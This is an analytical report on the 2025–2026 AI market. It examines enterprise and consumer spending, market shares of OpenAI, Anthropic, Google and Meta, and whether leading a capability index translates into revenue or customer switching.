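a16z also found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were running Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its newest models. Many OpenAI customers still used older models that "work well enough." A company whose chatbot already answers staff questions about holiday rules has little reason to pay for a better model. For that kind of work, a capability lead may bring in new customers without earning much more from the existing ones.

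### Google's falling share

Google's case suggests that capable models do not always win business customers. Gemini 3 Pro led the ECI in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than two points behind the leader in February 2026. By September, Google's share of API spending had fallen from 21% to 9%.

The timing of Menlo's survey makes it a weaker counterexample than it seems. The polling company Morning Consult ran the survey between September 8 and 26, according to 岳. That was a few weeks after Google's lag on the ECI had reached eight months and just before the first Gemini 4 model came out, so Menlo measured Google's share when Google's models were unusually far behind.

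Google's sales on OpenRouter have since recovered. After the launch of Gemini 4 Neon, Google's share of OpenRouter customers' spending on Google and Anthropic models rose more than ten points in a week, to 51.5%, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026). The companies in Menlo's survey will probably take longer to switch.

Google's weakness in coding explains another part of the fall. By Menlo's figures, coding grew from about 23% to 44% of spending on AI applications in a year, so the share spent on everything else shrank from 77% to 56%. If API spending shifted in the same way, and Google sold nothing for coding but kept its share of other work, its overall share would have fallen from 21% to about 15%. That would account for half of the actual drop. The true effect could be larger because coding agents use so many tokens.

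Google's sales also lean toward cheap models. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors there was "tons of demand" for the inexpensive Flash models. Google's APIs were processing about 16 billion tokens a minute in the spring, or 23 trillion a day, somewhat more than OpenAI's API at the end of March. Yet Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of spending is more than three times Google's. Either Google's customers pay much less per token or many of them fall outside the group Menlo surveys.

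An API survey probably misses some of Google's business because Google bundles Gemini with its office software. In October 2026, Kurian announced an agent that works inside Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Google's other office programs (*Gemini at Work 2026*, Kurian 2026). A company that gets Gemini this way may never buy an API token. This explanation fits the Enterprise Technology Research survey reported by SaaStr, in which the share of companies using Gemini and planning to keep it rose from 27% to 40% in the year to March 2026. SaaStr thinks the most likely reason is that these companies already had contracts with Google. But the survey ended before Google's worst months, and it doesn't measure how much companies spend.

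Google's cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.71 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). This is weak evidence of how much businesses use Gemini, because the total includes computing power that Google rents to other AI developers. Anthropic alone has committed to pay Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion over the coming years. Pichai's claim that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use Gemini Enterprise is also weak evidence, since a small trial may count as use.

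The design of Menlo's survey could account for a few points of the drop. A small number of heavy users dominate the totals. The average company spent about 2.5 times as much on AI as it had planned, but the median company spent only 1.2 times as much, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). Including a few more or fewer heavy Gemini customers in the sample could therefore move Google's share noticeably. Menlo's scope is also narrower than many readers assume. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, a comparison of 2025 estimates, removes $15 billion to $20 billion of cloud companies' AI revenue from outside the United States to match Menlo's total.

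Google's share of API spending probably fell, mostly because spending moved into coding, where Google was weak, and because Google went seven months without a new top model. If so, a general index like the ECI overstated how competitive Google was in the work that companies were paying most for. If Google's share is still near 9% a year after Gemini 4's release, its lag in the summer of 2026 was not the main cause of the decline.

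### Where established software companies win

Like Google, older software companies have the advantage of a product that customers already use, and they take most of the AI spending in several departments. The table combines figures from Menlo and SaaStr. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

| Type of work | Spending in 2026 | Growth in a year | Share of established companies | Leading suppliers |
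|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion | 7.7× | 4% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Customer service | $2.7 billion | 4.3× | – | Sierra, Decagon |
| IT operations | $1.6 billion | 2.3× | 91% | ServiceNow |
| Sales | $1.4 billion | 3.6× | – | Clay, Monaco |
| Marketing | $1.2 billion | 1.8× | – | – |
| Human resources | $0.9 billion | 2.5× | 68% | Workday |
| Data science | – | – | 88% | Databricks, Snowflake |

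SaaStr attributes the 91% share in IT to ServiceNow alone and the 68% share in human resources to Workday alone. Menlo reports both figures as the combined shares of established companies, which is the safer reading.

ServiceNow sells software that many companies use to track IT help requests, and Workday keeps payroll and personnel records. If an employee asks an AI agent for two weeks of parental leave, the agent has to look up the employee's contract and remaining leave, check the company's rules, get a manager's approval and enter the dates in the payroll system. Almost any recent model can understand the request. It is harder to get access to the records and permission to change them, which Workday already has.

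Menlo found little evidence that companies are replacing such systems with AI. Of the additional money companies spent on AI in 2026, 55% was new budget and 22% came from software budgets. Established suppliers kept more than half of that 22% by selling AI versions of their own products. Their strongest categories are small and grow more slowly than customer service and sales, where startups lead.

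A developer can still earn money in a category that an established software company wins, because that company usually relies on outside models. For example, Sacra reports that Anthropic has a $200 million partnership with Snowflake that makes Claude available to Snowflake's customers. But the software company then chooses the model, and its customers may not know or care which one it is.

### What else decides a purchase

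A company usually checks whether it is allowed to use a supplier before it compares model quality. Its security staff review how the supplier protects data, who can see it and where the servers are. A supplier that has already passed this review has an advantage. In a16z's survey, large companies that preferred established suppliers cited trust, integration with their existing systems and simpler purchasing.

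Data retention can rule out a model at this stage. Developers often keep customers' prompts and the model's answers for a while, partly to look for misuse. A hospital or law firm may need a promise that the developer keeps nothing, an arrangement known as zero data retention. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention issues, which Anthropic discusses in its prospectus, among the reasons for the company's weak third quarter, but he doesn't estimate how much revenue they cost. Customers who need zero retention can instead use Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the American host Fireworks offers on US servers without keeping any data.

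A supplier's legal standing matters most to customers that work for governments. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Such a designation can matter more to a military contractor than any benchmark score. Anthropic probably lost some defense-related business as a result, but those buyers are a small part of the market, and its revenue run rate more than doubled between February and April.

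Cloud contracts can help developers sell their models. Many large companies commit to spending a set amount with Amazon, Microsoft or Google over several years, and buying a model through the same provider can count toward that amount. Claude is available from all three. Cloud providers seem to matter less for trust than they used to. a16z found that about 80% of large companies were comfortable using models hosted by the developers themselves, up from about 40% in March 2024.

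Reliability becomes more important once a company has built a model into its daily work. A service that is up 99.5% of the time is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, which a customer service department would notice. Developers also need enough computing power for busy hours. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Short-term compute costs much more than compute under long contracts, and it was the main reason for Anthropic's operating loss. Pichai told investors that Google, too, was still short of capacity in July.

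Discounts matter especially in 2026 because so many companies use more AI than they planned. Suppose a company buys a year's worth of tokens at 20% off and runs out in August. If the developer won't renew the discount, the company pays 25% more per token for the rest of the year. Anthropic can be strict with such customers while its models are in demand, but The Information reports that its strictness has created an opening for OpenAI.

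### Which platform companies build on

Using VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, Marshall also compared how many companies use each agent platform with how many make it their main one. These platforms control which agents run, what each may do and what happens when a step fails. Of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's platform, 52 (69%) made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 (38%) that used Anthropic's. The same calculation gives 60% for Google's (39 of 65).

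Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 31-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points for random samples of this size. The sample's skew toward mid-sized companies outside technology may explain some of the gap, because Anthropic is strongest among programmers.

Google's cloud sells Claude, so some companies on Google's platform may be running Anthropic's models. That may help explain why Google ranked second in this survey while Menlo put Google's share of API spending at only 9%.

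Marshall's figures on future plans favor Anthropic relative to current use. Among companies considering a new, additional or replacement platform in the next 12 months, 36 named Anthropic, compared with 45 that already used it. For OpenAI, the figures were 41 and 75. Considering a platform doesn't commit a company to using it, so this is weaker evidence than what companies have already built.

Many buyers would rather not depend on one developer. A third of the respondents expected to combine a developer's platform with outside software by the end of 2026. The most common worry about letting a developer run the whole system was that it would be inflexible about other models and tools. Several Fortune 500 executives said much the same about models in Axios' *The AI spending flip* (March 2026). In a16z's survey, 81% of large companies were using or testing at least three model families.

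### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's filing gives the clearest view of how much companies spend once they become customers. About 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 2026, and together they supply about three-quarters of the company's revenue. More than 1,900 of them brought in over $1 million, and about 250 brought in over $10 million, according to Rijo.

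Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now pay, in total, about nine times what they paid then. For example, a customer whose monthly spending rose from $10,000 in September 2025 to $90,000 in September 2026 has a retention of 900%. The overall figure includes customers that cut their spending or left. A mature software company would usually be pleased with 120%.

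The rate implies that most of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. Its revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $16.96 billion a year later. At nine times the earlier figure, customers who were already paying a year before would account for $12.4 billion, or nearly three-quarters, of the later revenue. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic may calculate retention over a different period.

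This growth is consistent with customers handing over more work as models improve, but it doesn't show how much of that work was outside coding. Retention measures past spending, so it doesn't guarantee that customers will keep spending. A 900% rate also depends on how little customers spent a year earlier, so it will fall even if they remain satisfied.

Anthropic depends heavily on a few customers. Its five largest supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion, according to Sacra. They averaged $1.7 billion each, and none supplied more than 10% of revenue. Its revenue seems to be getting less concentrated. The top five supplied 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half.

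Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue over the nine months, so stricter enforcement could also cost it $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over a similar period.

Selling applications as well as models can also drive customers away. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Spellbook had a reason to leave even if Claude was no worse at reading contracts, because its payments to Anthropic helped fund a competitor.

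## Consumer assistants

ChatGPT has had the largest audience of any AI assistant since late 2022, regardless of which company led the ECI. Programmers and business buyers often try several models on the same job and pay more for the one that does it best, but most people who ask an assistant for a recipe or help with a letter don't compare models or pay extra for a better one.

### Why a better model wins fewer consumers

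Today's models handle everyday questions well, so most users notice little difference between the best model and the third best. Suppose one assistant answers 97% of ordinary questions correctly and a rival answers 95%. A person who asks ten questions a week would get, on average, one extra wrong answer from the rival every five weeks, and might not notice it. Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* finds that people use generative AI more for personal purposes than for work, and people don't run automatic tests on personal writing such as a birthday speech.

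Most users don't get the best model. On October 9, 2026, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, its lightest model. Four days later it released Gemini 4 Argon, which consumers can use only on the paid AI Pro and Ultra plans (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). A developer can therefore move up the index without improving the answers most of its users get.

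Habit also keeps people using the same assistant. ChatGPT was the first one many people tried, and its name came to stand for AI assistants in general. An assistant that comes with a phone or a search page takes no effort to find. If an assistant has stored a user's past conversations and can draw on them, the user loses that benefit by switching to a new one.

Microsoft's Copilot is well behind ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Forrester, even though it comes with Windows and has relied mainly on OpenAI's models. Since Copilot and ChatGPT have had similar models, the gap between them must come mostly from the product and the brand.

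### Who pays for ChatGPT

OpenAI said on September 29, 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported. The company repeated the figure at a press briefing on December 2 and also announced more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to 东方财富网's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026).

ChatGPT's paying subscribers, including business users, rose from about 59 million in February to 100 million in December, or by about 70%. Their share of weekly users rose from 6.6% to a little over 8%. Many reports said that the number of subscribers had doubled since February, when OpenAI announced more than 50 million, but that figure covered only consumer plans, while the December figure includes business plans (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). ChatGPT also had more than 9 million paying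 business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that only about 3% of the world's 1.8 billion AI users paid for a premium service. It divided actual spending of $12 billion by the $432 billion that would be spent in a year if every user paid $20 a month. The true percentage would be somewhat higher if some subscribers paid less than $20.

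In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and sold them to both consumers and businesses. According to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, finance chief Sarah Friar told Yahoo Finance that business revenue doubled from the previous quarter while consumer revenue rose 20%. Each now brings in about half of OpenAI's revenue, or roughly $5 billion a quarter. The better models may have increased business sales much more than consumer sales, but new products for office workers and programmers came out at the same time, and business revenue started from a smaller base.

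### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. By August 31 they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The ads go to people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI says that it labels them clearly, that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see private chats (杨, *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*, 2026). Anthropic mocked the idea of chatbot ads in its first Super Bowl campaign.

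A billion dollars is about 2% of OpenAI's total run rate. Divided among the more than 900 million weekly users who weren't paying in August, it is about a dollar a year each, compared with $240 from a subscriber who pays $20 a month. At the list price of GPT-6.2 Astra, a 500-token answer costs two cents, so a dollar would buy about 50 answers, or one a week. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices, but a developer with so little revenue per free user still has a reason to give free users a cheaper model.

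Google's search business earned $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua, about 250 times what ChatGPT's ads brought in. ChatGPT's ads may be less effective than their growth suggests. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI's announcement, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they weren't getting results. Some of the early spending may have come from advertisers' trial budgets.

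If ads grow, they will further weaken the link between capability and revenue. Ad income depends on how many people use an assistant and how often, so a cheap model that people like may earn as much as the most capable one.

### ChatGPT when OpenAI was ahead and behind

OpenAI held first place on the ECI from December 11, 2025 to June 9, 2026, then trailed Anthropic until early September. If consumers chose the assistant with the best model, ChatGPT should have grown faster while OpenAI led than while it trailed.

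| Date in 2026 | ChatGPT's weekly users | OpenAI on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | More than 900 million | First |
| End of June | About 980 million | Narrowly second |
| August | 1 billion | Second |
| Late September | 1.2 billion | First, or close to it |

The June figure is calculated from 孙's report that OpenAI added about 22 million paying and 200 million free users in the third quarter.

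ChatGPT's growth was slow while OpenAI led. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there seven months late. ChatGPT passed that mark in August 2026, when OpenAI was no longer in the lead.

The jump from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users is harder to interpret. It took only about seven weeks, and two events during that period may have contributed: the release of a better model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 4, and students' return to school. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* also notes that OpenAI described the late-September figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could cover more than ChatGPT.

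ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, according to the audience measurement company Comscore (Keys, 2026), even though OpenAI was first on the index for all but the last three weeks of that period. ChatGPT's audience still grew, from 59 million to 99 million visitors in the year to June, but the market grew faster, and new users were more willing to use other assistants.

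### How much of Gemini's growth came from the model

Google's Gemini app took the largest part of the share that ChatGPT lost, rising from 17% to 30% of American prompts between January and June. Axios credited Google's better models. The alternative explanation is distribution, since Google can put Gemini in front of anyone who owns an Android phone or uses its search engine. Rijo collected the user counts that Alphabet gave with its quarterly results:

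| Results for | Gemini app's monthly users | Average gain per quarter | Google's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 650 million | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro, behind GPT-5 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | More than 750 million | 100 million | Gemini 3 Pro, first for 23 days |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 950 million | 100 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro, losing ground |
| Third quarter of 2026 | More than 1 billion | 50 million | Eight months behind by August |

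Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and the Gemini app gained about 100 million users that quarter. It gained just as many per quarter in the first half of 2026, after Google had lost first place. Its biggest recent gain came before Gemini 3 Pro, when OpenAI had the better model. Alphabet reported 450 million users in July 2025, and the app added about 200 million in the next three months. The usual explanation is Nano Banana, an image editor that Google released in August and that people shared widely. It improved Google's capabilities in a way that the ECI doesn't measure.

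The model may still have affected how much people used the app. Gemini's share of American prompts rose by three-quarters in the first half of 2026, while its worldwide user count rose by only about a quarter. Unless the American audience grew much faster than the rest, the typical user was sending more prompts. Distribution gets people to try an assistant, but they keep using it only if they find it useful. The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 could be a delayed effect of falling behind, or it could have happened because fewer potential users were left.

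Distribution seems to explain a good part of Gemini's user total. The News in Data reports that in May 2026 the research firm Sensor Tower estimated Gemini's monthly users at 662 million, well under the 900 million Google announced that month. Google may be counting people who reach Gemini through a button on an Android phone. If that explains the whole difference, about a quarter of the 900 million come that way. Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated ChatGPT's monthly users at 1.1 billion.

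Apple agreed in January 2026 to use Google's models in a new version of Siri. This probably added little to these numbers, because people who talk to Siri are unlikely to count as users of the Gemini app. But the agreement shows how a developer can reach hundreds of millions of people through a contract with one company, without any of them choosing its model.

Google's search engine reaches even more people than the app. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI had helped raise search query growth to its highest rate in five years, according to Xinhua. Google is now bringing agents to search, and Pichai said the company would build the experience before making money from them.

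The October cut to free accounts is an unusually clean test of whether consumers care which model they use. If Gemini's user count keeps rising at the same pace while most people are on Flash-Lite, the better models can't have been what attracted users.

### Meta's Muse

In August 2026, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse, a name it also uses for its models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October 21. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) quotes him calling Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". But Meta has never ranked first on the ECI, so Muse attracted its first users without having the best model.

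The likely reason is Meta's reach. Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger together have 3.64 billion daily users, and Meta can advertise to them for free. Ten million accounts is an impressive start, but it is under 3% of the two countries' population, and some people who set up an account will never use it again.

Meta's older assistant, Meta AI, shows that fast growth in users may not lead to heavy use. It reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, by the company's count, faster than Gemini or ChatGPT. Most of those people came across it in an app they had opened for another reason. But Forrester finds that consumers use ChatGPT and Gemini far more, and Meta has not published a new total for Meta AI since May 2025.

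Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more money per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). Meta's third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion works out at about $6 a month for each daily user worldwide, though the figure is much higher in rich countries. A $20 subscription would be well above the worldwide average, before the cost of compute. That cost is still a problem, because Zuckerberg told analysts he wanted to make Muse ten times as efficient within a year and expected it to take several years to become highly profitable, according to *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (东方财富网, 2026).

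### Claude's small but busy audience

Anthropic has done much less well with consumers than with businesses. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Nate Elliott, an Emarketer analyst, told MediaPost that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform." Setting the forecast beside Comscore's figures gives a rough idea of how heavily people use each assistant:

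| Assistant | Share of US internet users, 2026 forecast | Share of US prompts, June 2026 | Prompts per user, with ChatGPT as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36.6% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Gemini | 27.4% | 30% | 0.8 |
| Claude | 5.4% | 11% | 1.5 |

These ratios fit the idea that people who seek out an assistant use it more than people who find it on their phone. They are approximate. Comscore did not publish its panel size or a margin of error, and the forecast may predate much of Claude's growth in the spring.

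Similarweb, another research firm, estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. By Comscore's count, conversations with Claude on American desktop computers rose from 1.1 million in October 2025 to nearly 40 million in April 2026, then fell to 22.3 million in June.

Several events between October and April could have caused the rise. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February, the month of its Super Bowl campaign. Its dispute with the Pentagon brought it general news coverage at about the same time, and Claude Code was spreading among programmers, who may also have used Claude for other things. The published figures are too far apart in time to distinguish the effects of these events.

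A lead on the ECI was not one of them, because Anthropic had none between October and April. It took first place on June 9, but desktop use that month was 44% below its April level. Some of that fall was probably seasonal, since Gemini also slowed in early summer, and some people may have moved to the phone app. But a jump caused by news or advertising would fade in much the same way, as curious users went back to their usual assistant.

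### Agents that buy, book and send email

Personal agents could make capability matter more to consumers, because an agent's mistakes are easy to notice. A person may never find out that a chatbot gave the wrong date for a battle, but will notice a plane ticket for the wrong day. If an agent makes ten bookings or purchases a month and gets 2% of them wrong, its owner has to sort out a mistake every five months on average. At an error rate of 0.5%, that happens every 20 months. People who have had to fight for a refund might well pay for the more reliable agent.

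OpenAI's agents, called Dots, came to the $20 Plus plan on December 2. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot might notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the store's price-match policy and start a refund request once the owner approves. This takes many steps across several websites and accounts, so a better model should succeed more often. Dots are also available only to paying customers, who have already shown that they want more than the free service.

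Other features of agents favor the companies that consumers already use. An agent needs access to its owner's email, calendar, messages and payment details. Google runs many people's email, Meta runs their messaging apps, and ChatGPT has years of some users' conversations. A Dot also learns its owner's preferences, and owners can't delete its memories one by one, according to 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*. A weaker agent is safer to use if it asks for approval before each purchase, which reduces the advantage of a better one.

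Consumers have barely begun to shop with AI. Payments involving AI were under 1% of the total on Black Friday 2026, 송 reports. People are using AI more in general, though. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,500 Americans by the venture capital firm Goodwater Capital, 24% said they used it every day, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. Worry about AI also rose, which could hold back agents in particular, since giving an agent a bank card takes more trust than asking it a question.

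Capability will probably matter first as a minimum standard. An agent that often buys the wrong thing will lose its users, however many people see it advertised in WhatsApp. Once several agents are reliable enough for ordinary errands, the one that already has a person's email and payment details will again have the advantage. Muse's first 10 million accounts are limited evidence, because opening an account is free. Much better evidence would be how many of those people let Muse spend their money and whether they keep using it after a bad purchase.

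## How quickly customers switch when the lead changes hands

Businesses switch AI assistants more readily than consumers, who mostly stay with the one they know. Anthropic passed OpenAI on the ECI in June 2026, and OpenAI retook first place in September. Comparing the two companies' sales over those months gives some idea of how fast businesses switch, but the comparison is imprecise because prices, products and government orders changed at the same time.

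### Revenue in the second and third quarters

Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, according to the filing figures that Rijo reports. Subtracting the second quarter from its first-half total gives $4.73 billion for the first. OpenAI publishes no accounts, but *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects press reports of $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. The second-quarter figure was up 18%, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first quarter.

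| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic's growth | – | 144% | 47% |
| Revenue Anthropic added | – | $6.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| OpenAI's growth | – | 18% | 49% |
| Revenue OpenAI added | – | $1.0 billion | $3.3 billion |
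| Anthropic's share of the two companies' total | 45% | 63% | 63% |

Anthropic stopped gaining on OpenAI in the third quarter but did not lose ground. The growth rates look like a reversal, and the Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes OpenAI as having regained momentum. But the two companies grew at almost the same rate, so Anthropic's share of their combined revenue stayed at 63%. Anthropic added $2.1 billion more revenue than OpenAI, though its share of their new revenue fell from 87% in the second quarter to 62% in the third. Anthropic's gross accounting raises its share by two or three points, which doesn't affect the trend.

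Some slowdown was inevitable, because growth of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue 35-fold in a year. One more quarter at that rate would have brought Anthropic $28 billion in revenue, more than the two companies' actual combined total.

Most of OpenAI's revenue increase came from businesses. At the growth rates its finance chief gave, business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion. The two starting figures add up to the reported total of $6.7 billion.

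The timing does not fit the theory that sales follow the top score. Anthropic grew fastest in the second quarter, when OpenAI held first place on the ECI for all but the last three weeks. Anthropic's growth then slowed in a quarter when it led for about two of the three months. A one-quarter delay doesn't explain the pattern either, since OpenAI led all through the first quarter and grew only 18% in the second. Anthropic's strength in coding explains its spring growth better than its position on a general index does.

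### What else changed in those months

GPT-6 Astra can account for only part of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, because it came out on September 4 and was on sale for 27 of the quarter's 92 days. GPT-5.6 Sol, on sale from July 9, had more time to bring in revenue, and it scored slightly below Anthropic's Fable 5.

A government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its top models on June 12, three days after it released Fable 5. Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026). The withdrawal cut second-quarter sales and ended on the first day of the third quarter, so if anything it made third-quarter growth look better and does not directly explain the slowdown. It may still have done harm indirectly, if companies that were about to try Fable tried something else.

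Fable 5 also sold poorly once it was back. In July, Ramp's customers spent about 75% as much on it as on GPT-5.6 Sol, IT之家 reports. Opus 4.8 took 28% of their spending on Anthropic that month and Fable 5 took 8%, according to Ramp figures in Willison (2026), although Fable 5 scored almost five points higher on the ECI. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blamed the weak sales on the model's cost and data terms, according to Kitson. Anthropic had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days. 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal article, adds that some users disliked the model's safety restrictions.

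Both companies cut prices. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million. Without them, its growth would have been 52% instead of 47%, so they account for only about five points of the 97-point drop in growth. Their true effect is probably smaller, because lower prices also encourage customers to use more.

OpenAI cut prices more deeply. In late July, it lowered the prices of two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, by up to 80%, according to 许 (2026) in *AI交易裂缝扩大*. That was three days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. After an 80% cut, a customer has to buy five times as many tokens to spend the same amount. Part of OpenAI's gain may therefore have come from lower prices rather than from its recovery on the index.

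Anthropic was also short of compute. 凤凰网 reports that demand for Claude Code was so strong in the spring that the service often went down. Some customers may have moved work to OpenAI because they couldn't get enough capacity on Claude, even if they preferred it.

### Who switches, and how fast

First-time buyers shift fastest because they have no existing vendor to leave. According to Ramp data reported by Axios in March 2026, companies buying AI for the first time split their spending 60/40 between OpenAI and Anthropic in early December. The split was even by early January, and Anthropic's share was above 73% by mid-March. OpenAI led the ECI for almost all of that time, but Anthropic's coding agent was catching on.

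OpenRouter's customers moved the other way, toward OpenAI. OpenRouter looked at about 120,000 businesses that use both companies' models and found that Anthropic's share of their spending on the two fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half by September, according to 凤凰网. The businesses are mostly AI startups, along with some older technology companies and a few large ones.

OpenRouter was also small compared with the developers' own services. a16z's *State of AI* reported in late 2025 that OpenRouter handled just over a trillion tokens a day, against about 8.6 trillion a day through OpenAI's API that October. A large shift among OpenRouter's customers could therefore be barely visible in a developer's accounts.

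Ramp's monthly count of firms that pay each developer hardly changed. The table combines Kharazian's October figures with figures from three earlier Ramp posts, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The May and September figures are calculated from the monthly changes Ramp reported.

| Month in 2026 | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI | Anthropic's lead in points |
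|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | 39.6% | 1.4 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 3.1 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

The share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI rose by almost a percentage point in September, the month of Astra, while Anthropic's share slipped slightly. A month later Anthropic's lead was wider than before. From June to September OpenAI's share rose by only 1.1 points, while its business revenue doubled. If Ramp's customers are typical, nearly all of the added revenue came from firms that were already paying OpenAI.

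A company can switch without canceling anything. Suppose it spent $80,000 on Claude and $20,000 on OpenAI's models in June, then $50,000 on each in September. Ramp's index would count it as a customer of both Anthropic and OpenAI in both months, even though its spending with OpenAI rose 150%. Most switching therefore shows up in spending figures but not in customer counts.

A small number of buyers decide how large these shifts are. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the top 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services firms. 许 cites an estimate by the data firm YipitData that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers accounted for 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. Firms like these have engineers who can test a new model in an afternoon,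 so a few hundred purchasing decisions could noticeably change a developer's quarterly results.

### The stall at the end of the year

OpenAI's recovery did not last. Its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's target, which implies a target of around $62 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, takes the run rate and the shortfall from a Wall Street Journal report that relies on anonymous sources.

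The Journal partly blamed OpenAI's flat sales on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that model came out in November, so it can't explain why sales were already flat in October. The Journal's other explanation, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), was that existing customers had not raised their spending.

Customers don't seem to have moved to Anthropic in large numbers. Among Ramp's customers, spending on tokens rose 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic in October. Estimates of Anthropic's run rate also barely rose in November, though they may not be strictly comparable. This looks more like a pause in the whole market than another change of leader. Of the two companies, only OpenAI was publicly reported to have missed its target.

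Meanwhile xAI, well behind the leaders, was gaining customers quickly. The share of Ramp's firms paying xAI, which Ramp now lists as SpaceXAI, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October alone. Kharazian credits its coding product and a popular agent, and expects xAI to push down prices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheap subscriptions can easily raise a customer count, so the rise is little evidence yet of how much money xAI will take from the other two.

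### Are models interchangeable?

If customers move this easily, the developers may have nothing that lets them keep charging high prices. This argument usually goes by the title of an internal Google memo from April 2023, "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI." A moat is an advantage that competitors can't copy or wear away. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) sets out the version that critics of AI companies' valuations now use. In this version, rival models perform about equally well and buyers can easily replace one with another, so competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the models. Efficiency gains then push that cost toward zero, and no developer earns back what it spent on training.

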